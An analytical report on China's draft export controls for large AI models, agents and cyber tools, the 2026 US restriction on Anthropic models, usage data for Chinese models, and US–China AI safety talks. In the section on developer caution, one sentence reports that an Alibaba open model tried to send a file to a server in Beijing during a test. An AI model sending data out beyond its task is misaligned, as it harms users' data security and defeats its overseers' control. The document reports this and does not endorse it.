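The consultation on the 23 AI entries closed on 15 November. The ministries propose to prohibit exports under six of them and require licences for the other 17. As of early December no final version had appeared. *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), by the South Korean law firm Yulchon, described the final scope as undecided on 1 December, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still called the draft a proposed amendment two days later.

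In January 2025 MOFCOM was consulting on whether to restrict a technology for making battery materials, and the previous revision of the catalogue took effect about six months later, on 15 July. At that pace, the AI entries would take effect around April 2027. The ministries can move faster once they have decided, since the 2020 revision took effect on the day they published it.

### Models trained on sensitive data

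Under two of the AI entries, the ministries would prohibit exports of large models that provide services after being trained on China's "core data", and require licences for those trained on "important data". China's internet regulator broadly defines important data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Core data is a narrower and more sensitive category in Chinese data law.

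A developer can avoid the important-data entry if the public can lawfully obtain the data. Otherwise, Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain, important data must make up no more than 0.1% of the training data, and the developer must also meet three conditions:

- the data has not materially improved the model's ability to help develop core technologies in the field concerned
- the developer has taken the necessary security measures
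- the model does not reproduce the data in its answers

The 0.1% allowance may be fairly generous. For DeepSeek's V3, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, it would come to 14.8 billion tokens, roughly the length of 150,000 books, though it is unclear whether MOFCOM would measure the share in tokens. The other conditions could be harder to meet. Large models can memorise passages from their training data, and testing thousands of prompts would not prove that a model never reproduces them.

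It is also hard for a developer to know whether it has used important data. Regulators have set out detailed criteria for only some industries, and the car industry is the furthest along, according to Mondaq. A company that bought hospital or mapping records for training might have to guess whether they count as important data.

### Three tests for large models

A separate entry covers the "core technology" of large models, regardless of their training data. This includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for making training or use more efficient. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that exporting any one of these may fall under the entry, even if the company never delivers a complete model.

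The entry applies if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on certain measures at the time of export

The computing test probably does not cover any Chinese model yet. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that the Chinese models with the most training compute used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold. MOFCOM says it referred to international practice. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, California's AI safety law SB 53 and the 2025 US control on model weights set the same threshold.

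The size test covers more models. Epoch counted four Chinese models since mid-2024 with at least two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek and Z.ai have models with close to or more than one trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to reach the size threshold.

The two tests give different results because of mixture of experts, a design that Chinese developers favour because they are short of computing. Such a model has many parts but uses only a few of them for each token. The name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, for example, suggests a model with 2.4 trillion parameters that uses 95 billion at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per active parameter for each token. A model that used all 2.4 trillion parameters for every token would therefore reach 10²⁶ FLOP after about 7 trillion tokens, less than half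 the number DeepSeek used to train V3, while one that used 95 billion at a time would need about 175 trillion.

The size test is weak because developers choose how large a model to build. ChinaTalk suggests they might release models just under two trillion parameters. If Z.ai is right about GLM-5.4, that model, with only 750 billion parameters, performs like some models above the threshold, and only the ranking test could cover it.

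The ranking test is vaguer. ChinaTalk reports that it refers to public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations in China and abroad and by large industry platforms. These evaluations can rank models on overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or "others", and a top-ten place on any one measure may be enough. A fairly weak model could qualify because it is cheap and widely used.

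### A mistake in some press accounts

According to Akin, the draft has separate entries for models trained on important data and for the core technology of models with at least two trillion parameters. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that the exceptions for important data don't exempt a model from the core-technology entry. The Straits Times merged the two entries, reporting that the draft would restrict the core technology of models that meet both conditions.

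On the newspaper's reading, a developer could export a 2.4-trillion-parameter model trained only on public web pages without a licence, as long as it was not in the top ten. It could also export a small model trained on sensitive geological surveys. Under the draft, the large model's weights would need a licence because of their size, and the small model would need one because of its training data, unless it met one of the exceptions.

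### Agents, cyber tools and other AI entries

The ministries would require export licences for technology that lets AI agents plan tasks, work together, use tools and make decisions in competition with others, if it reaches specified performance scores. The performance measures include how long a chain of actions the agent can carry out and how often it succeeds. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that a product is not restricted simply because it works as an agent. The ministries would prohibit exports of high-performance agents designed specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

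The ministries would also ban exports of AI that writes malicious code, or keeps altering it to avoid detection, if the AI meets technical thresholds and could attack sensitive systems. AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities would need a licence, presumably because defenders need it too. A Chinese equivalent of Mythos 5 would probably fall under this entry if it met the benchmarks, whatever its size.

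Other entries have little to do with models, such as designs for AI chips with stacked components and for 3D flash memory, and technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. The ministries would also restrict exports of voice identification, translation between Chinese and China's minority languages, and software that detects AI-generated media with at least 98% accuracy and recall (the share of fakes it catches). They would prohibit exports of some detection systems that reach 95%, if those systems address risks from sending China's network data abroad. Controls on detectors make some sense, since a forger who had the detector could adjust a fake until it passed.

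### An example: a model with two trillion parameters

Suppose a Shanghai developer has trained a model with two trillion parameters, using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and no core or important data. The model meets the size test, and the developer has not yet published the weights.

| Route | Registration now | Licence under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access from servers in China | Probably not | No |
| Publishing the weights | Probably, but MOFCOM has not said so | Automatic licence for the release |
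| Deployment on servers abroad | Yes if a foreign affiliate receives the right to use the model, otherwise probably | Yes, automatic on the developer's own cloud |
| Licensing or sale to a foreign company | Yes | Yes, with ordinary review |

#### Hosted access

MOFCOM's Q&A excludes hosted access from the controls, so a customer in Jakarta could use the model through an API without the developer needing a licence. This clarifies the law, since the 2025 legal note on Mondaq had warned that letting foreign customers call an algorithm remotely might count as a technology export. The developer would still have to separately assess any model files or controlled technical documents it sent the customer.

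MOFCOM's exclusion applies to the rules that will take effect with the catalogue, not to the current registration duty, although the same reasoning should apply to both. It also covers only "restricted" models, so it does not establish that a company could offer foreigners hosted access to a model in the prohibited category, such as one trained on core data.

#### Publishing the weights

The draft does not cover weights that are already public, but releasing weights for the first time may itself be an export. MOFCOM includes open-sourcing AI technology among the exports that could get automatic licences, which implies that a developer would need a licence to release its weights. After the release, anyone could copy the weights without permission, but the developer would still need a licence to export checkpoints or source code that it had kept private.

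For now, the developer would be wise to register before uploading the weights, because an open licence lets people abroad use technology from China, much like the licensing that companies must register. ChinaTalk suggests that the form's question about exports without a contract may refer to open releases and to code shared within a corporate group.

#### Servers abroad

If the developer runs the model in Frankfurt, MOFCOM would treat this as an export, but would grant an automatic licence where the risks are "relatively controllable", such as on the developer's own cloud. It has not said whether that includes servers rented from an American cloud company. If the cloud company itself held the weights and sold access to the model, the arrangement would look more like licensing the model.

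The registration duty clearly applies if the developer gives a German subsidiary the right to run the model. Chinese technology-export rules do not exempt transfers within a corporate group, according to the 2025 legal note. If the developer operates the servers itself, the deployment does not quite fit any of the named transactions. But MOFCOM calls such a deployment an export, so registering would be safer.

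#### Licensing or sale

If a German bank wants a Chinese model's weights on its own machines, the developer currently must register the deal. Under the draft, the developer would need the same two-stage approval as for any restricted technology, which can take nine weeks, not counting negotiations. Selling the rights to the model outright would require the same approval.

*中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01, suggests an easier procedure. It describes automatic licences as available for foreign licensing that doesn't transfer ownership, without mentioning any limit to one industry. In the announcement, as IT之家 reproduced it, that arrangement applies only to biomedicine.

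A foreign company could also buy the developer. The developer currently has to register such a change of control, and ChinaTalk expects these deals to need an export licence under the revised catalogue. According to the 2025 legal note, officials in different provinces disagreed under the older rules about whether buying shares in a company counted as exporting its technology.

### Why Beijing drafted the controls

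MOFCOM describes the revision as routine and says it is not aimed at any country. It justifies the AI entries by arguing that tools for writing malicious code could be used against infrastructure, defence and government systems, and could also threaten other countries if non-state groups obtained them. It says it offers automatic licences because it also wants to encourage open source and international cooperation. It consulted research institutes, industry bodies and major companies before publishing the draft, and promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced.

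Ryan Etzcorn of the consulting firm Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that the draft was "more than routine maintenance" because it covers industries in which China has a growing edge. Chinese analysts make a similar point more approvingly in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, saying that China used to rely on imported technology but now also exports it and needs to stop core technologies from leaving.

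#### Safety

The safety argument fits the cyber entries much better than the entry on large models. If officials feared misuse of a two-trillion-parameter model, publication should worry them most, because anyone could download the weights and remove the safeguards. Yet the developer in the example would get an automatic licence to publish the weights but face an ordinary review to give them to one German bank. MOFCOM's offer of automatic licences for open-sourcing also seems to cover restricted cyber tools, such as software that finds vulnerabilities.

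If developers had to file before each release, officials would at least know what was coming and could ask them to withhold something. But MOFCOM has not described such a review.

#### Leverage

Because the catalogue has recent entries on rare earths and batteries, ChinaTalk sees it as a set of dependencies that Beijing can use as weapons. HK01's commentary welcomes this, arguing that the United States controls chips and the equipment to make them, and that China can now restrict things in which it has the advantage.

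China has much less leverage over AI models than over rare earths. Few countries can replace Chinese rare-earth processing quickly, but a bank that can't get a Chinese model's weights can pay for an American model or use the open weights it already has. The controls would give Beijing more influence over future models, because foreign companies that build products on Chinese open-weight models need new versions. If MOFCOM stopped granting automatic licences, those companies would have to wait for new versions or switch to other models.

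MOFCOM also promises easier exports to members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. This suggests that MOFCOM also sees access to AI technology as a diplomatic favour.

#### A reply to Washington

The Taiwanese report *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片* (聯合新聞網) describes the draft as retaliation for American restrictions on AI chips, but it offers no evidence of that motive and reports MOFCOM's denial. Chinese officials were probably thinking about American policy, because they were consulting companies about new controls by July, the month after Lutnick cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5.

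If the draft is meant as retaliation, it is mild, because Americans could still use Chinese models through an API and download published weights. A dispute over chips also doesn't explain why the ministries included gene therapy in the draft.

#### Keeping companies Chinese

The evidence most strongly suggests that Beijing wants to keep promising companies and their technology in Chinese hands. In July, two people involved in the talks said that MOFCOM had asked leading AI and chip companies how to stop the West from buying Chinese technology and star start-ups, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported that one proposal was closer scrutiny of foreign acquisitions, especially of companies that make agents. Beijing had blocked the sale of one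 such company, Manus, to Meta in April.

The draft would let Chinese AI companies expand abroad fairly easily but make it harder to sell the companies or their core technology to foreigners. Companies could get automatic licences to build their own data centres abroad and do joint research with foreign resources. They would have to register changes to foreign control, and the draft's list of controlled technologies includes agent technology. In biomedicine, the ministries would ban transferring ownership of Chinese gene-therapy platforms abroad but let companies license them.

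TechRepublic reported a July proposal to bar the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from making advanced chips designed by companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. In October the ministries instead offered automatic licences for sending chip designs abroad for manufacture. They may have decided that Chinese companies relied too heavily on foreign factories for a ban.

Officials may not see protecting companies and protecting the country as separate aims. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property affects national security.

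### The problem with a moving ranking

The top-ten ranking test would keep the controls up to date automatically, whereas MOFCOM would have to revise a fixed threshold as models improve. The test would also cover small models that perform as well as much larger ones.

But a developer can't know in advance whether its model will be in the top ten, because that depends on other companies' models. For example, a developer might begin negotiating with a Japanese customer when its model ranks twelfth on a coding benchmark. If two higher-ranked models disappear from the table before the developer delivers the weights, its model moves into the top ten and it now needs a licence. A model can also drop out of the ranking while officials are reviewing the licence application.

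Rankings also disagree because they use different tests and scoring methods, and MOFCOM has not said which rankings count. The safety measure could have the odd effect of requiring a developer to get a licence because its model did well on a safety benchmark. MOFCOM could solve much of this by publishing a list of covered models every few months, or by fixing a model's status when the parties start negotiating.

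According to Mondaq's 2026 note, lawyers disagree about whether each new version sent to equipment already abroad is a new export. If it is, a company might need to check the rankings before every update.

### Unclear terms for open releases

MOFCOM promises automatic licences for open-source releases, saying that these exports should be able to go ahead more or less as soon as the developer files. It does not say what officials would check or whether they could refuse a licence. A developer releasing weights also has no particular recipient, destination or price to enter on a form designed for contracts.

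It is also unclear whether a release counts as open source if the developer withholds the training data or restricts what users may do. The abandoned US rule exempted weights only if the developer put no restrictions on redistributing them. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal do not describe a comparable test in the Chinese draft. If MOFCOM took a strict view of open source, a developer that published its weights but charged large companies for commercial use might need an ordinary licence.

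These questions matter more as models grow. Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and The Straits Times expects the restrictions to hamper development. MOFCOM calls the controls "precise and limited", which may be true for the thousands of smaller models Chinese companies make but less so for the flagships, most of which may soon exceed the size threshold. ChinaTalk points out that developers also have a reason to publish large models before the ministries finish the list.

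Past practice suggests that officials may not apply the entries as broadly as they are written. Read literally, the catalogue's 2020 entry on recommendation algorithms could cover software that many internet companies use. But the 2025 legal note reports that few companies had applied for licences under it. Officials decided case by case, did not publish the results, and may have considered a company's market share and fame as well as its technology. A little-known start-up might therefore export a top-ten model unnoticed, while Moonshot or Alibaba would have to assume officials were watching.

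## What the restrictions did to access to advanced models

China's draft has not yet stopped anyone from using a model. The June order against Anthropic did, but it had little effect on most users. Claude Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, and its customers could go back to the models they had used a week earlier. Organisations outside the United States that used Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their own systems had to wait much longer to regain access.

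### Who lost access in June

| Who | What they lost | For how long | What they could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 customers everywhere | Fable 5 | 19 days | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
| American organisations on the approved list | Mythos 5 | 14 days | Anthropic's other models |
| Mythos 5 users in other countries | Mythos 5 | More than a month | Anthropic's other models |
| OpenAI customers outside the preview | GPT-5.6 | 13 days' delay | GPT-5.5 |

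Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few companies can have built much on it. *Who pulls the plug* (Mishcon de Reya, 2026) points out that Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous public flagship, kept working. Americans and foreigners lost access to Fable 5 for exactly the same length of time.

Anthropic is not known to have published figures for lost use or revenue. Its phrase "hundreds of millions of people" presumably describes how many could have used Fable 5, not how many did. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a small consultancy relaying a Forbes report, wrote that Anthropic was offering partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June if they cancelled by 20 June. Some people had evidently paid to use Fable 5, but the offer doesn't show how many.

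Mythos 5 had far fewer users, and losing it probably mattered more to them. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had access, and cites the Financial Times for a list of countries that includes France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Australia and South Korea. The organisations worked in energy, water, health and telecommunications. By the second half of July only the approved American organisations had it back. The letter did not name Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic had given to selected organisations in April, so some of the others may have kept access to that.

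Consultants told companies to expect more such restrictions. Gartner (2026) called the order the first time a government had blocked access to a live foundation model (a large general-purpose model), but Italy's data protection authority had forced OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT there for about four weeks in 2023. The June order was unusual because the developer's own government issued it and it applied worldwide. Forrester's *Total Recall* blamed companies' reliance on a single supplier more than it blamed the government. It recommended testing substitutes in advance, running some models locally and finding suppliers in other regions. These recommendations are not evidence that companies took those steps.

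### How other governments answered

The order overshadowed the discussion of AI when G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains in France three days later. President Emmanuel Macron called it "strictly nationalist" but thought it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). At a lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, he warned that American AI companies would themselves suffer if Washington "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", the National Law Review reports.

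Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, argued that democracies needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect their critical infrastructure. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with Washington. None of the three threatened to retaliate.

Delegations and Lutnick discussed a "trusted partner" status that could cover countries and companies. Under one version, governments and their cybersecurity agencies would vet organisations that wanted access, according to Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The summit ended without an agreement, and Clubic reports that Washington also rejected a request for a bilateral exemption. Nine days later Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but all were American organisations.

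Macron also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down, but the Associated Press report gives no amount. The report also mentions a package of measures on technological independence, but the European Commission had unveiled it earlier in June, before the order. The national AI programmes in India, Japan and South Korea can't be assumed to be responses to the order either. The order gave their supporters a better argument, but it is hard to find money that a government committed because of it.

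An opinion article in the Indian business newspaper Mint argued that Washington had moved from controlling chips to controlling who may use the AI built with them. The article described this as paradoxical because the United States had built its lead partly on talent from around the world, and the order also applied to foreign researchers at American laboratories.

For now, domestic models can only partly replace restricted foreign ones. According to the National Law Review, the United States and China account for roughly 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. It also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and no more than eight from any other country. Many national models start from American or Chinese open weights. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think and the current version of Singapore's SEA-LION are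 both based on Alibaba's Qwen. India's Sarvam and France's Mistral have joined a coalition that Nvidia set up in March 2026 to develop open models, according to Shivam.

Singapore can't be sure of getting the next Qwen, but neither Beijing nor Alibaba can remotely turn off the one it has already downloaded. The National Law Review therefore seems too pessimistic about the risk Macron described when it concludes that a country building on such a base "does not escape the choice" between the two powers.

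### Chinese models on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is the first place to check whether the June order drove customers towards Chinese models. This American marketplace forwards programmers' requests to more than 400 models and publishes weekly counts of the tokens each model processes, including both the user's text and the model's answer.

Chinese models were growing quickly on OpenRouter well before June. They averaged 11% of its traffic in 2025 and exceeded 30% in every week from 8 February 2026, with peaks of 46%, according to CNBC figures in The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, also cites CNBC but gives a range of 6–13% for February.

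The often-repeated 61% figure for Chinese models' share of tokens is misleading because it covers only the ten most popular models on OpenRouter. According to ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка* (2026), Chinese models processed 5.3 trillion of the 8.7 trillion tokens that went through those ten in one week of late February. OpenRouter's total traffic that week was 12.1 trillion tokens, so those Chinese models had about 44% of it. The National Law Review gives 61% as the Chinese share of all tokens in mid-2026, which may be the same number without the top-ten qualification.

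Later totals come from Global Times and from two reports by a Chinese financial news service, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026):

| Week in 2026 | Chinese models (trillion tokens) | US models (trillion tokens) | Whole platform (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 61.2 | 21.8 | 127 |
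| 5–11 October | 86.7 | 19.0 | 172 |
| 16–22 November | 111.2 | 19.2 | 210 |

The Chinese and American totals leave more than a third of each week's traffic unexplained, far more than models from other countries are likely to account for. The totals probably cover only the nine most-used models. In October, the five leading models, all Chinese, processed about 81.8 trillion tokens, which leaves only 4.9 trillion of the Chinese total for every other Chinese model on the platform, about what one model in ninth place would process. If the totals do cover only nine models, Chinese models had at least 53% of the traffic in November and American models at least 9%, but these figures aren't enough to calculate the full shares.

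Token counts also don't measure customers or revenue. An agent that rereads a large program at every step can use more tokens in an afternoon than an office worker does in months, and agents made up over half of OpenRouter's output by February. Yicai Global reports that OpenRouter's data omit traffic through developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, companies' own machines and consumer apps. ChatGPT and Claude get most of their use through some of these channels. Yicai Global also notes that foreign rivals remain highly competitive for valuable tasks that customers pay more for.

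### Did the June order move customers?

Yicai Global reported in November that Chinese models had led the weekly count for 30 weeks in a row. That run began in the week of 27 April, more than six weeks before Lutnick's letter.

Price is a simpler explanation. Chinese open models cost 60–90% less than American ones, an OpenRouter employee told CNBC. In February MiniMax charged $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens for its M2.5 model, while Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said the switch saved millions. But customers also care about quality. Global Times reports that DeepSeek sharply raised prices for its flagship models in mid-August, and it still led the rankings in October, though with a lighter "Flash" model.

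New releases account for much of the autumn's growth. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, released in October, processed 65 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, almost a third of the platform's total. Since mid-September, the combined total for Chinese models had grown by only 50 trillion, while the total for American models had barely changed. This suggests that most of the Chinese growth was new work rather than work taken from American models.

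The order could still have had an effect that OpenRouter doesn't show. A German company worried that the US could cut off its access would have little reason to choose another American intermediary. It would be more likely to download a model and run it on its own servers, which OpenRouter does not count. The order's effect is also hard to separate from that of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in mid-June, while Fable 5 was offline. Some companies that adopted a Chinese model that month would have done so anyway because a good free one had just appeared.

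None of the reports on these rankings cites a study that separates the order's effect from the effects of price and new releases. A study could compare companies inside and outside the United States before and after 12 June. Both groups lost Fable 5, but only the foreign companies had a reason to fear that Washington would single them out next time. If foreign companies moved to Chinese models faster than similar American companies, fear of a cut-off would be a plausible cause. OpenRouter or a large cloud company would have the data.

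### Downloads from Hugging Face

Downloads are a closer measure of local use, but they have different faults. Alibaba's Qwen family had passed a billion downloads by mid-2026 and was the base for roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to the National Law Review. The Review also cites a US government evaluation that found downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped Hugging Face's ranking with 968,000 downloads, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top five spots in global usage ranking*.

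Hugging Face counts downloads by requests for certain files, so an automated test that fetches a model every night adds a download each time, while a bank that downloads a model once and uses it for a year may add only one. Copies from other sites or colleagues are not counted. Few of Kimi K3's 968,000 downloads can have led to anyone running the full model, since its weights take up almost three terabytes at one byte per parameter. The share of derivative models is better evidence of use because someone had to do further work to make each one, though many are hobby projects.

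These figures also do not compare the weeks before and after 12 June. They show that Chinese open models were already popular when the order came, so companies that wanted an alternative had one available.

### What Chinese developers did after 16 October

Developers mostly kept releasing models after Announcement 48. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed "the procedures for open-sourcing and authorising overseas use", according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). If this is right, the process took less than a week, and officials already seem to expect developers to file before publishing weights, which the announcement left unclear. The account did not name the models. It was meant to reassure people about the controls, so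 it was unlikely to mention a developer still waiting.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was a better test because it has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the draft's size threshold. Moonshot opened hosted access on 23 October and promised to publish the weights. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that it did so on 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that they are on Hugging Face. Moonshot had the incentive ChinaTalk described to publish before the draft became final, but it is not clear that it hurried.

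It is unclear whether K3.1 Pro's licence fits what MOFCOM means by open source. Anyone may use, change and redistribute the model, but a company that offers it to others as a service and earns more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

On 16 November, the day after the consultation closed, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, as a hosted model only and kept its weights private. It promised smaller open versions soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Alibaba had also kept the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max private in 2025, so the draft isn't needed to explain the decision. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) nevertheless presents it as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba charges $4.50 per million output tokens and earns more if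 customers can't run the model themselves. The draft would also let it publish a large model under an automatic licence, so size alone gave it little reason to withhold the weights.

The draft may have had more influence on what the models can do. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities after the ministries proposed to ban exports of AI that could attack critical infrastructure. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training. Moonshot says the published model solves 81% of the problems on a difficult cyber benchmark, against 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. If that test is representative, the published model is only slightly less useful to an attacker.

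Developers had other reasons for caution. In October CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. That month the Canadian developer Cohere said that one of Alibaba's open models had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test. Z.ai had reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before publishing it in August, two months before the draft.

There is little sign of the other responses that observers expected. People who described the delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 to Reuters attributed them to American measures. GLM-5.4 is well below the size threshold, but Z.ai plans a successor above it, so the company does not seem to be avoiding the controls. No report on the draft describes a company that has moved abroad because of it. A developer considering such a move would know what happened to Manus and would now have to register a change to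 foreign control.

Keeping models small would not exempt every developer from licensing. If MOFCOM accepted OpenRouter's figures for its ranking test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 would need a licence regardless of its size.

### A user in a third country

A hospital group in Pune, India, that wants a model to summarise patient records could pay for a hosted American model or download a Chinese one.

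| | Hosted American model | Downloaded Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can end current use | The developer, or Washington through the developer | Nobody abroad |
| Next version | Available while access lasts | The developer may keep it closed, or Beijing may refuse a licence |
| Quality in mid-2026 | The best available | Six to eight months behind, by US government estimates |
| Where patients' data go | The provider's servers | The hospital's own machines |
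| What the hospital must supply | An account | Chips, electricity and staff |

A hospital cut off from a hosted model would have to find a replacement that day. If it instead ran a Chinese open-weight model and Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, its existing model would still summarise records as well as before, while competitors' models improved. The hospital might want to switch after a year or two, but it would have had time to choose a replacement.

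Downloading a model gives its user less independence if the model is very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights alone would fill about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, at one byte per parameter. A hospital is unlikely to buy that many chips and would probably rent them from a cloud company. If that company is American, the hospital again depends on a provider that the US government can restrict. A model a quarter of that size fits on one eight-chip server that the hospital could own. The US government could not switch off that server, though it could still restrict sales of more chips.

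The hospital could also use both, sending difficult cases to an American model and keeping a smaller Chinese one as a backup in case the American model becomes unavailable. It would already have tested the backup on its own records. Forrester's advice is similar. Using both costs more because staff have to maintain and check two systems, and it works only while someone keeps publishing weights good enough for a backup. Alibaba has promised smaller open versions of Qwen4, which would suit the hospital better than the flagship it withheld.

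## What the restrictions did to US–China work on AI safety

While the American and Chinese governments restricted each other's AI in 2026, they also negotiated about AI accidents and misuse, often through the same officials. By early December they had promised to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and the US Treasury Secretary had reported an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government had published details. The trade measures brought new complaints into the talks but did not stop them. They are probably a greater threat to model testing than to the talks, because testers need access to the models.

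### From Geneva to the September summit

The two governments first met formally about AI in Geneva in May 2024, when American officials raised China's misuse of the technology and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on it. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. Trade negotiators now coordinated the contacts. One practical reason, according to analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai, was that the trade teams met often and had a stable channel. The analysts also expected the change to shift the dialogue towards trade and export controls.

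Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed on 20 September that the US and Chinese governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He made the proposal during trade talks at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan and described a communication channel, not a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. The Chinese negotiators, led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not say at the time whether they accepted Bessent's proposal.

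MOFCOM later said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue at this round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping arrived in Washington a few days after the Manhattan meeting, and he and Trump agreed to set up the incident channel and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

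### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next exchange to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep them under human control (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI.

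Bessent's wording leaves the scope of that agreement unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first said humans should take part in "any military decisions" made by AI, then said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". An air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an operator would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

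No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike may not really control the decision.

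Xi and President Biden had already agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in their written accounts. The 2026 agreement is broader if Bessent described it accurately, but it is less well documented.

Trump told reporters on 20 November that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not explain what the guardrails would contain or when the governments would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). In Shenzhen he had warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The two statements are compatible if he objects only to rules that bind many countries, but it is hard to know what he agreed to until there is a text.

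### How the American and Chinese accounts differ

The two governments described the September summit in almost the same words, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The main difference is that the White House used "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI of any ability, while the Chinese government used "AI". The accounts of Shenzhen differ more.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
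|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange, as announced in September | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Agenda | Risks and benefits, and in Bessent's speech also testing before release and human control | Risks and benefits |
| Military decisions | Bessent says humans must be involved | Xi says AI in general must stay under human control |
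| Joint guardrails | Trump says Xi agreed | Not in Xi's reported remarks |

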